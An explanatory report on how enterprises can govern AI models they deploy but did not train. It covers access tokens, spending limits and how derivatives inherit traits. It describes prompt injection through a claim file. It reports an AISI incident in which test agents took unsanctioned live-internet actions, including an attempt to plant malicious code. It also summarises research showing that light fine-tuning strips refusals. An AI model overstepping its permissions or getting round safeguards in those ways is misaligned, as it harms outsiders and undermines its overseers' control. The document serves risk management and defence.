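# Governing AI models an enterprise deploys but did not create or inspect

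## The models enterprises inherit and what they cannot see in them

Many businesses now run AI agents, programs in which a language model reads a task, chooses the next step and carries it out through other software, for example by searching a database or sending a letter. Most of these businesses use a model that an AI company trained and that other firms or volunteers have often altered since. An inherited model is one that an enterprise deploys but did not train. The enterprise chooses which accounts the agent can use and what those accounts permit, but it had no say in what the model learned and usually has no full record of its training.

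Such models are common in business software. SlashData, a research firm, and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, surveyed 1,494 developers in May 2026 who were adding AI functions to their applications. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 79% of them used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. At organisations with more than 1,000 people, 57% of the professional developers who used open models ran them in production, compared with 73% of those who used closed models.

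Use of open-weight models also grew quickly on a gateway that Databricks, a data and AI company, runs for businesses to send requests to models. Their share of tokens (the word fragments that models process) rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in early November, Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026) reported. A few heavy users could account for much of the rise, because the share is measured by volume.

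### Weights, foundation models and derivatives

A language model is a very long calculation. Software splits the input text into tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes those lists through dozens of layers. Each layer multiplies them by large tables of fixed numbers. The calculation ends with a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The fixed numbers in the tables are the model's weights. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, describes them as numerical values that the model learned in training and that determine its output. Training sets the weights automatically, without an engineer choosing each one. A computer compares the model's predictions with example text, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

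An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private and usually sells access through an online service.

A foundation model is a general-purpose model, trained at large scale, from which others build derivatives. A derivative is a model made by changing another model's weights or by formal distillation from it. The several ways to make one differ a good deal in how much they change the original.

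Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, such as an insurer's past letters, so that the weights shift towards that kind of work. An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of newly trained numbers to them. In the common low-rank form, a table of weights W becomes W + BA, where B and A are two thin tables. If W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, it holds 26.2 million numbers, while B and A at a width of 16 together hold 163,840. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them, and needs no further training. Quantization stores each weight less precisely. A model with 14 billion weights takes up about 28 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 7 gigabytes at 4 bits, but the smaller version has a rounding error in almost every weight.

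Unlike the other methods, distillation can pass on a model's behaviour without passing on any of its weights. A developer trains a new "student" model to reproduce the outputs of an existing "teacher".

Developers also stack these steps. One developer fine-tunes a foundation model, another merges the result with a different fine-tune, and a third quantizes the merged model and uploads it. A model's lineage, which many sources call model provenance, is the chain of models its weights derive from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped these chains among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. One example is the family of IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which had 147 members across five generations. Eighteen derived directly from IBM's model, five as fine-tunes and the rest as quantizations. Only two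 of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had derivatives of their own, and the remaining 128 models all descend from them. A business that picked a member of this family at random would most likely get a model at least two alterations away from what IBM released.

The people who make these alterations have become a distinct part of the industry. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face and found a surge in organisations that fine-tune, quantize or repackage other developers' models. The online group lmstudio-community, which distributes ready-to-run copies of other developers' models, had the largest share of downloads among models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Its share was 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

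Enterprises that want their own derivative of a model tend to have someone else make it. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, based its 2026 report on a September survey of 400 US enterprise decision-makers. The share of AI developers who did any post-training, meaning further training after a model's initial large-scale run, rose only from 6% to 10% in a year, according to 观察者网's account of the report, *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). Of those who did, 91% relied on outside partners.

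### Three ways of getting a model

What an enterprise can find out about a model depends heavily on how it gets it.

| Way of getting the model | What the enterprise can see | What it cannot see | Who can change the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Its own prompts, the outputs, the provider's documentation | Weights, internal activity, training data | The provider |
| Hosted fine-tune | Prompts, outputs, documentation and the examples it supplied for fine-tuning | Weights before and after fine-tuning, internal activity, the base model's training data | The provider; the enterprise can order further training where the provider offers it |
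| Downloaded weights | Weights, internal activity, outputs, any documentation that came with the files | Usually the training data and the details of earlier alterations | The enterprise |

With a hosted service, the provider runs the model on its own computers and the enterprise sends prompts over a network. The customer sees only inputs and outputs, which security researchers call black-box access. Documentation supplies some of the missing information, but less than it used to. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the most capable systems are the least transparent, and that developers increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and even the number of parameters (in practice, weights).

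The provider also decides how long the model stays available. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. Some models on its schedule get less notice. For example, OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, three months later.

In a hosted fine-tune, the enterprise uploads training examples, and the provider trains the model and keeps it. The enterprise knows exactly what data it added but almost nothing about the base model. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same day as their base model. It is also winding down self-serve fine-tuning, and existing customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. By contrast, in February 2026 Microsoft employee davevoutila (2026) announced in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning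 gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that current customers could keep training versions of those two models on Microsoft's Foundry platform. According to the post, hundreds of customers had already put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions.

An enterprise that downloads a model's weights has white-box access, which means it can examine the weights and record what happens inside the model as it runs. It can also keep an exact copy for as long as it likes, and no supplier can withdraw or replace that copy. It can keep its prompts on its own systems too. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide from the law firm Cooley, contrasts models that run inside a company's own environment with hosted ones that require it to send prompts and data to a third party. The guide also warns that a company running its own copy may have no indemnity, meaning that no supplier is bound by contract to cover its losses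 if the outputs infringe copyright or cause harm. The company may also have to supply safety controls that a provider would otherwise run, a joint Microsoft and NVIDIA paper cautions, as described in Markovic's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

An enterprise can use an open-weight model without holding its weights. The open-weight share in the Databricks figures covers only models that Databricks hosts, so the customers using them have black-box access. They could download the published weights and study them, but they would still be trusting the host to run those same weights. Some enterprises lack even the basic knowledge of which of their models are open-weight. In a small September 2026 survey with 102 respondents, VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) found that 27% of the enterprises that answered could not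 say with confidence which ones were, or did not know.

### Holding the weights without understanding them

White-box access to a model tells a company much less than having the source code of ordinary software. A programmer who wants to know whether a payment system sends large claims to a human can search the code for the line that compares the amount with a threshold. A model's weights contain no such line. If the model has learned to treat large claims differently, that behavior is spread across a great many weights, which also take part in everything else the model does. An engineer can read the value of any one weight, say 0.0173, but can't tell from it how the model treats claims.

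Researchers can compare a model's weights with those of other models, or record its internal activity and look for patterns that accompany a certain behaviour. These experiments have error rates and test only what researchers thought to look for, so they do not fully reveal how the model works.

An enterprise usually cannot fall back on examining the model's training data either. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data accounted for 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. The site serves hobbyists as well as companies and hosts image generators as well as language models, so the figures describe enterprise use only loosely, but the decline is clear. In 2025, for the first time, downloads of models with open weights but undisclosed training data overtook downloads of models that meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI.

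A model card is a developer's description of a model's intended use, performance and risks. Laufer and colleagues found cards for about 67% of the models on Hugging Face, and half of those cards had fewer than about 240 words. A derivative model's card also tends to be shorter than its parent's and to contain more template and automatically generated text, even though the derivative has more alterations to explain.

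### An insurer with two inherited models

A hypothetical insurer uses two agents. Its claims agent runs on a 14-billion-parameter model that a vendor fine-tuned from an open-weight base. The insurer holds the weights and runs the model on its own servers. The agent handles 50,000 requests a day, reading claim files, writing letters to customers and approving payments of up to 500 euros. The other is a coding agent that the insurer's programmers use through a hosted service.

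The insurer trained neither model. It can open the claims model's files and measure them, but it did not see how the base model was trained or what the vendor did to it afterward. For the coding agent, it has only outputs, documentation and a contract. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 requests would be hard to catch in a trial of a few thousand, but the claims agent handles so many requests that the fault would occur about every other day.

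Capability, authority and propensity are easy to confuse in these agents. Capability is what a model can do when given suitable inputs and tools. (In computer security, the word also means a token that grants access.) Authority is what an agent is permitted to do in the enterprise's systems. Propensity is what a model tends to do.

Suppose the claims model can write a convincing fake repair invoice. That is a capability, and it came with the weights. The 500-euro limit on payments is part of the agent's authority. The insurer set that limit and could cut it to 100 euros without changing the model's ability to forge an invoice. The model's propensity is how often it would actually forge one, perhaps because a file lacks an invoice and its instructions are to complete the file. The insurer can look up the agent's authority in its own settings, but it must infer capability and propensity from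 tests, from the weights or from what suppliers disclose.

Enterprises already have mature tools for governing authority. Identity and access controls establish who or what is making a request and allow or deny it, and every insurer uses them for its staff. Can they also govern the capability that comes with a model the insurer did not make? What assurance can the insurer get about whatever these controls leave ungoverned, given that it did not see how the model was made?

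## What identity and access controls can and cannot limit

Identity and access controls can stop the insurer's claims agent from paying more than a set sum or opening files unrelated to its work. They can do this whichever model the agent runs on, even one whose training nobody at the insurer saw. They have much less effect on how the agent behaves within those limits, which depends largely on the model.

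### One payment, step by step

Suppose a claims handler asks the agent to settle claim 48213, for a broken window. The agent reads the file and proposes to pay 320 euros. Before the payment is made, the insurer's systems have to establish which program is making the request, whom it is acting for, and whether it is allowed to make this payment.

The agent needs its own identity. SPIFFE, an open standard, is one way to provide it. A service on the insurer's network checks which program the agent is and which machine it is running on, then issues it a short-lived cryptographic certificate. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by NIST, the US standards agency, argues that every agent should have its own identifier and credentials, because so many people let agents use theirs. The insurer's coding agent could easily end up running on a programmer's laptop under the programmer's account.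 It could then do anything the programmer can, and nobody reading the logs could tell which of them had deleted a database.

The handler then has to delegate the task. She has already logged in through OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one system confirm a user's identity to another. The agent sends evidence of her login, together with its own certificate, to an authorisation server, which issues a token, or digital pass, for this task. Under a sensible policy, the token carries only permissions that the agent and the handler both have. If she may approve 5,000 euros and the agent may approve 500, the limit is 500. If she handles only property claims, the agent cannot open health claims on her behalf. When the agent works through a queue at night with no handler present, it has only its own permissions. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a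 NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists linking agents to particular users in this way among its aims, so that people remain accountable for what automated systems do.

The token itself is a short signed record. For this payment it might contain the following.

| Entry | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| User | The claims handler | The agent gets no permission that she lacks |
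| Agent | The claims agent | The logs show that the agent made the request for her |
| Audience | The payments system | Other systems reject the token |
| Scope | Approve payment on claim 48213, up to 500 euros | The token is no use for other claims or larger sums |
| Expiry | Five minutes from issue | A stolen token soon stops working |
| Key | The agent's public key | A thief also needs the matching private key |

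Many agents still use much cruder credentials, such as API keys. An API key is a fixed password for a program that often works for months, gives access to a whole service and can be used by anyone who obtains it. Tokens under OAuth 2.0, the main authorisation standard, can also be too broad if their scope is a general label such as "payments". A newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, allows scopes as narrow as the one in the table. In September 2026 NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. The guidelines cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to Jadhav's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (2026).

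The last step is the tool call, during which the model never needs to handle the token. The model produces text that names a tool, here the payments system, and gives the claim number and the amount. The software around the model turns this text into a request and attaches the token. The payments system checks the token, then sends a description of the request to a policy decision point, a separate service that holds the insurer's rules. The description identifies the claims agent, the handler it is acting for and the action, which is to approve 320 euros on claim 48213. The service checks whether the handler is responsible for the claim, whether the amount is within the limit and whether the day's budget has run out, then returns "permit" or "deny". AuthZEN, a specification from the OpenID Foundation, the industry body behind OpenID Connect, standardises this exchange so that different companies'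 products can work together.

None of these checks depends on the model's weights. The model calculated the figure of 320 euros, and the payments system would also have accepted 280 or 480. An agent's identity record usually doesn't list the model it runs on, though an enterprise can add it.

Few enterprises are likely to have every step in place. In a March 2026 submission to NIST, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a mismatch between the fine-grained decisions that people and agents expect from identity systems and what organisations have deployed. NIST's work is also at an early stage. Its concept paper, largely a list of questions, drew over 600 formal responses, and the project to demonstrate the answers was still being planned in November, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). Between the concept paper and November, NIST published Booth's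 *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

### Why a permission is not a measure of ability

Even if every step works perfectly, there is an argument that access controls govern an agent's authority and leave its capability alone. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An access rule depends on who is acting, what action they request and which resource it affects.
2. A model's capability shows in which permitted action the agent chooses and in how well it carries that action out.
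3. Access rules therefore bound the reach of an agent's effects, but not their quality or purpose.

A reader commenting on NIST's post reached much the same view: "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission." But permissions can block some actions, as when a payments system refuses an agent's payment, so the reader goes too far in also writing that permissions cannot control agents' actions.

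Real access rules often depend on more than the actor, the action and the resource. They can include the amount, the time of day, the total paid so far and whether the repair firm is on an approved list. The insurer could also require the invoice number to match a record at the repair firm. Each such condition leaves less to the model's judgement. But to check whether 320 euros is the right amount for this particular window, a rule would have to interpret the photographs, the policy and the handler's notes. It would in effect be a second claims assessor, probably running on another model, and the insurer would have the same doubts about that one. The first premise is therefore too narrow as a description of modern access rules, but the argument still holds, because the model must still judge everything the insurer cannot turn into a definite condition, which is a great deal in claims handling.

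Access controls can also fail to account for who is behind a request. Norm Hardy described a case in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions, had permission to write usage statistics into a system directory that also held the computer company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records. Every check passed because the compiler was using its own authority to carry out the user's instruction.

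Text in the material an agent reads can confuse it in the same way. This is called prompt injection. Suppose the file for claim 48213 contains a planted instruction to pay claim 51877 as well. If the agent has standing permission to pay any claim, both payments look proper. A token that covers only claim 48213 blocks the extra payment. Hardy proposed a similar remedy, in which a program receives a permission together with the name of the thing it applies to. But the token doesn't help if the planted text is instead a statement that an assessor has already confirmed 480 euros for claim 48213, because the token permits that payment. Whether the agent acts on the planted text depends on the model and the instructions given to it.

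The principle of least privilege is the best objection to the second premise. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which says that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. They mainly wanted to limit the damage from accidents and errors. But access controls that follow the principle strictly enough also restrain capability indirectly, by leaving a model very few opportunities to use it. If the claims agent could only pay a fixed 80 euros or pass the claim to a human, an excellent model and a mediocre one could do similar amounts of harm. Likewise, a model that is good at forging invoices cannot use that skill in the insurer's systems if the agent cannot create documents.

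The insurer uses a language model because the job involves choices that nobody has written down. Even the smallest set of privileges for handling claims lets the model decide which claims to pay and write letters about them. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when its required actions "might not be fully predictable", and their paper leaves the question open. Least privilege also depends on the job rather than on who does it, so if the insurer replaced the claims model with one that was far better at deception, the job would need the same permissions.

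The word "reach" is a weak point in the conclusion too. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to keep that data from the program's owner. Cutting the program off from other files and programs is not enough. If the owner bills for its use, the program can encode private data in the bill. It can also vary the computer's speed in a pattern that another program can measure. Lampson used the term "covert channels" for channels not intended for communication, such as the computer's speed.

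The insurer is in much the same position when it runs its customers' files through a model it did not train. A rule can ensure that the agent reads only file 48213 and writes only to that customer, which keeps other customers' records out of the letter. But the file also holds a neighbour's witness statement with her phone number, and an investigator's private note that the claim looks suspicious. The rule would allow a letter that reveals either one, because the agent and the recipient are both permitted. The insurer can scan letters for phone numbers before they go out, but a paraphrase of the investigator's suspicions is much harder to catch. Access rules also limit an agent only where some system checks them, so they don't cover effects outside the insurer's systems, for example if a persuasive letter leads the customer to accept too little.

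### What a payment limit is worth

Suppose the claims agent approves 2,000 payments a day of up to 500 euros each. In the worst case, where every payment is wrong and for the full amount, the insurer's exposure is 2,000 × 500 = 1,000,000 euros a day. A daily budget of 50,000 euros cuts that exposure by 95%.

The budget caps the agent's spending whatever the model does, whether the agent overpays because someone tricked it, because of a rounding error in a quantized copy, or because of an unnoticed fault from training. The insurer can rely on this cap without understanding the model, and few other statements about an inherited model are as firm.

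The insurer must keep the count of spending outside the agent, where the agent cannot alter it. The payments system must also reserve each amount before paying it. Otherwise, it could approve several simultaneous requests against the same remaining money and together they would exceed the limit. The limit should apply to the shared payment account, because ten copies of the agent with separate budgets of 50,000 euros could spend 500,000 euros a day. Even with a single daily cap of 50,000 euros, an undetected fault that used up the whole budget every day would cost 1,000,000 euros in 20 days.

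A tight budget also delays honest customers. A budget of 50,000 euros covers 100 payments at the full 500 euros. If honest claims average 200 euros, the budget runs out after 250 of them, and the other 1,750 customers that day have to wait for a person. The insurer could count only the riskier payments towards the budget, such as those to new payees. But then the budget no longer limits losses on the rest, and the insurer is relying on its test of which payments are risky.

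Sending every payment to a human for approval would not solve this. One person approving 2,000 payments in an eight-hour day would have about 14 seconds for each. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who see too many requests learn to click "allow" without thinking.

Spending limits don't prevent harms that involve no spending. If the agent refuses 1,000 claims a day and is wrong about one in fifty, 20 customers a day don't receive money the insurer owes them, or 5,000 over 250 working days. An agent that refused every claim would still stay within its financial limits. The insurer could require a handler's approval for each refusal, which would help, but handlers would then have 1,000 more decisions to make each day. Spending limits also don't restrict what the agent discloses in the letters.

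Access logs may also fail to reveal a problem. Guidance from cybersecurity agencies, as reported by the trade publication Enterprise Security Tech, describes compromised agents with excessive permissions approving payments while appearing legitimate in audit logs. The same can happen with an uncompromised agent that has sensible permissions but poor judgement.

### Different models under the same permissions

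In December 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran an experiment that gives some idea of how much the choice of model can matter when the permissions stay the same. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace in which AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what style. Each agent then had $100 to spend. The agents posted items, haggled and closed deals in the workplace chat program Slack, without consulting anyone.

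Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only one market, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The models were compared in the mixed markets, which existed only for the study. Agents there had the same marketplace, budget and available actions whichever model they ran on, so there was no difference in their access.

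In the mixed markets, participants completed about two more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, which are large differences given an average price of about $20. One broken folding bicycle sold for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did, with the same seller and buyer both times. An access rule allowing the agent to sell the bicycle would have permitted both sales.

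Items offered by Opus were about seven percentage points more likely to sell, but the difference was not statistically significant. Anthropic cautions that if Opus found better opportunities, the price estimates could overstate its advantage in bargaining. That would matter little here, because the permissions did not limit its ability to find opportunities either. The participants were volunteers from one company trading with colleagues, so the dollar amounts probably do not apply to insurance.

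Two other results bear on what an enterprise would notice and control. On a seven-point fairness scale, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each mixed market, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its chance of selling, or on prices once Anthropic adjusted for asking prices. In this market, the model mattered more than the instructions, but participants chose only the instructions.

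Agents with equal permissions can also differ in their propensity to take unsanctioned actions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, found this by accident in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents on seven different models worked on a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, which a human reviewer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions.

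Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in a single run. Unsanctioned behaviour occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35, and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. These figures are not reliable estimates of the models' usual rates of misbehaviour, because most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity, and some agents picked up accounts and files that earlier agents had left behind. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its intended scope.

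The incident is relevant to access control because the agents did not break out of their test environment. AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools, but the permission was broad enough that some agents also used it to contact strangers. AISI responded partly by adding finer controls on network access, and it now wants containment that does not depend on "the model choosing not to test its boundaries". Narrowing the permission was sensible, but the need for it became clear only after a more capable model used the permission in a way AISI had not anticipated.

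All these limits also assume that the agent cannot defeat the software that enforces them. NIST cautions that even a tightly restricted agent may gain more access by exploiting a vulnerability or finding a forgotten credential.

### Controlling who may use a model

However, access rules can apply to the model itself, so that only some people and programs may use it. For example, an enterprise can block most of its staff and agents from using a model that can write attack software.

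OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, lets computer security workers prove who they are so that OpenAI's models refuse fewer of their requests for help with security tasks. One way to prove identity is to submit a photo of a government-issued ID (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced in April that the programme would grow to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the policy as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets to use their most sensitive capabilities.

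OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives examples of the three levels of access that existed by May. GPT-5.5 refused an ordinary user's request for a working demonstration of a published software flaw, but provided one to a verified defender. It refused the verified defender's request to try the demonstration on a live target, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, which had tighter access restrictions, allowed its user to do so. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

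In these examples, a person's identity determines which of a model's abilities they can use. Later versions restrict access to more capable models as well as more permissive ones. In August, OpenAI added "Blue" and "Red" tiers to Daybreak, its wider security project, as reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. In November, it released a model that it describes in *GPT‑6 Cyber* as better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Only a small number of approved customers could use it at first, according to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026).

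An enterprise can apply the same idea internally by sending all its agents' model requests through one gateway. The insurer's gateway might allow the claims agent to call only the claims model, and the coding agent to call only its hosted model. If the insurer's security team had access to a more permissive cyber model, the gateway could block everyone else from using it. These limits depend on sound identity controls, because an agent using a security engineer's login could also call the cyber model.

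The gateway can enforce a decision about which model is suitable for which work, but the knowledge behind that decision must come from elsewhere. If the insurer has wrongly concluded that the claims model is poor at forging documents, the gateway will let the claims agent use it every time. Permission to call a model also doesn't control how the model responds. In addition to checking identity, OpenAI filters requests and monitors for misuse, which it can do because the model runs on computers where the company can inspect the traffic.

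A provider's control over access to a model comes mostly from hosting it. Every request has to reach the provider's computers, so the provider can check the user each time, block a particular request or close an account. This control weakens when the provider has less information about users and their requests. OpenAI says it may limit access to its more permissive models for customers whose data it does not retain, and for those who reach the models through other companies' platforms, where it may know less about the user and the purpose of a request.

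Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the developer has no such checkpoint. It can ask for identification before the download, but afterwards the model runs without contacting the developer. The person who downloaded it can pass on a copy, and whoever runs a copy decides who may use it.

The insurer runs its claims model on its own servers, so its gateway can control which employees and agents call the model, much as OpenAI controls access to the models it hosts. The insurer also has to protect the model's files, which would fit on a memory stick. An employee who can read them can take them home and run the model outside all of the insurer's controls.

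Even perfect control over its own copy would not let the insurer control the base model, whose weights are public. A fraudster can download them and test fake repair invoices for weeks, looking for ones the base model accepts, without sending any requests to the insurer. The vendor's fine-tuning may make the claims model respond differently to those invoices, but the insurer cannot count on that.

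Restrictions on a hosted model also lose some of their value when a comparable model becomes available elsewhere. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (2026), O'Shei argues that limiting access gives selected defenders a head start, while the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software remain exposed to whatever becomes widely available later. The head start is still useful, especially if defenders use it to fix flaws. But when an enterprise chooses among models that anyone can download, no provider controls who uses them. The enterprise has to judge for itself what a model can do before deciding which of its agents may call it. For a derivative, the natural starting point is the model it was derived from.

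## What a derivative keeps from its parent model

The insurer's claims model began as a public base model, which other people have probably tested far more than the insurer could. Those test results are useful only if they still hold after the vendor's fine-tuning. Skills usually survive fine-tuning, but a model's trained habit of refusing harmful requests can disappear after very little further training. The evidence is mixed on whether hidden behaviours survive. A trait can also sometimes pass from one model to another through training data that never mentions it.

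### What each alteration does to the weights

Fine-tuning a model on an insurer's letters does little to make it forget French or Python, so the derivative mostly keeps both, along with anything unwanted that the letters don't cover. Fine-tuning still does some damage, because the same weights are used for many tasks and a change that improves one can worsen another.

Merging also keeps the base. Suppose two developers fine-tune the same base model, whose weights are W, and their training adds changes A and B. Averaging the two models gives

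½(W + A) + ½(W + B) = W + ½A + ½B.

The merged model keeps all of the base and half of each developer's change to the weights. But halving a change in the weights does not necessarily halve its effect on behaviour. If only one of the two models refuses harmful requests, you cannot tell from the arithmetic whether the merged model will.

Quantization rounds every weight, which can erase or enlarge a small change made by fine-tuning. Suppose the permitted values are 0.01 apart. If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.0173 to 0.0181, both values round to 0.02 and the change disappears. If it moves another weight from 0.0149 to 0.0152, the values round to 0.01 and 0.02, so a shift of 0.0003 becomes one of 0.01. Such errors tend to average out over billions of weights, so quantized copies usually perform much like the original, but this may not hold for every behaviour.

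Experiments on unrelated data, described below, have shown that a distilled student can pick up more from its teacher than the teacher's outputs visibly contain.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists merging, quantization and distillation among the changes that can impair a model's safety. Most research on whether safeguards survive such changes covers only fine-tuning, so there is much less evidence about merging, quantization and distillation.

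### Absent and suppressed skills

A model that fails at a task may never have learned it, or may have learned it and then been trained not to use it. Its answers can look the same in both cases, but further training shows the difference. Light fine-tuning can bring back a suppressed skill because it is still in the weights, whereas a developer has to teach an absent skill from scratch, with enough good examples to supply the knowledge. Jain and colleagues wrote in 2023 that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities and rarely alters them.

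Suppose the insurer's base model refuses to write fake repair invoices. It can probably write them, because its training data included many real ones. The vendor then fine-tunes it on thousands of examples in which the model always completes the task. The resulting claims model may now produce a fake invoice on request, even though nobody taught it forgery.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, compared the two conditions directly. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, and for some models they first removed biology documents that might help someone make a biological weapon. A keyword list flagged any document containing two or more suspect terms. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. For the last phase of training, a milder version used a small classifier to recheck the flagged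 documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The researchers measured the missing knowledge with exam questions on related but fairly harmless biology.

For comparison, the researchers took a model trained on the unfiltered data and suppressed the same knowledge with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity when a forbidden topic comes up. In ordinary tests, the filtered and suppressed models scored about equally low on questions about that knowledge, and neither lost much general ability.

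The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of text on the forbidden subject, over 10,000 steps. (A step is one update of the weights.) The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with existing safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text rapidly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models. The Wikipedia result matters more to most enterprises, since a vendor's fine-tuning usually isn't meant to remove safeguards.

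The protection has limits, some of them serious for an agent. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Circuit breaking hindered this, but no defence tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. An AI agent that handles insurance claims reads documents all day, so even if its base model had never seen a repair invoice, it would find a template in the first claim file it opened.

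Filtering training data also seems to work for knowledge but not for propensities. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to talk into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, which a filter can remove, while rudeness or willingness to help with a crime needs no precise knowledge. This explanation fits the results so far. Their experiments also used fairly weak models with no training as assistants, and the attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. They argue that good training data would be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing time.

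The review by Casper and colleagues, which shares several authors with *Deep Ignorance*, reaches a similar but more cautious view. They find that filtering out whole fields of science or engineering looks durable but filtering out niche scientific topics does not, and that one attempt to filter the data for OpenAI's gpt-oss models was ineffective. They leave open whether filtering could remove a skill closely tied to a useful one, as attacking computer systems is to defending them. This last case matters most for the insurer's coding agent, because finding and repairing a security flaw requires much of the same knowledge as exploiting one.

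Developers have also tried to build safeguards that survive modification of a finished model. Papers proposing such methods often report that the safeguards withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues report that even the best last only several hundred training steps when other teams test them. One likely reason is that developers train their safeguards against a narrow range of attacks and outsiders try different ones. In its November update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review for governments, described technical safeguards for open-weight models as immature. An enterprise will seldom find relevant test results in a developer's documentation. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight release, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying to break its safeguards by fine-tuning before publishing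 the weights.

### How little it takes to weaken refusals

Refusals are the best-studied example of suppression. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of prohibited use, and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed nearly any harmful instruction. The developers had used thousands or millions of examples to train the models to refuse.

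Another set of ten examples contained nothing openly harmful and only taught the models to put obedience first. This also weakened their refusals, so a provider cannot rely on screening the training data that customers upload. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on popular public collections of ordinary questions and answers, the refusals weakened too, though by less. They suggest that the models may have been forgetting their earlier safety training, or that training a model to be more helpful conflicts with training it to refuse.

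Those two models are long obsolete, but the outside tests that Casper and colleagues collected, some from 2025, still found that fine-tuning could undo standard safety training within dozens of steps. *Deep Ignorance* also shows that training on harmless Wikipedia text can make a much more elaborate safeguard fail. A vendor that fine-tunes a carefully tested base model and then advertises the base's safety results is therefore describing a different model.

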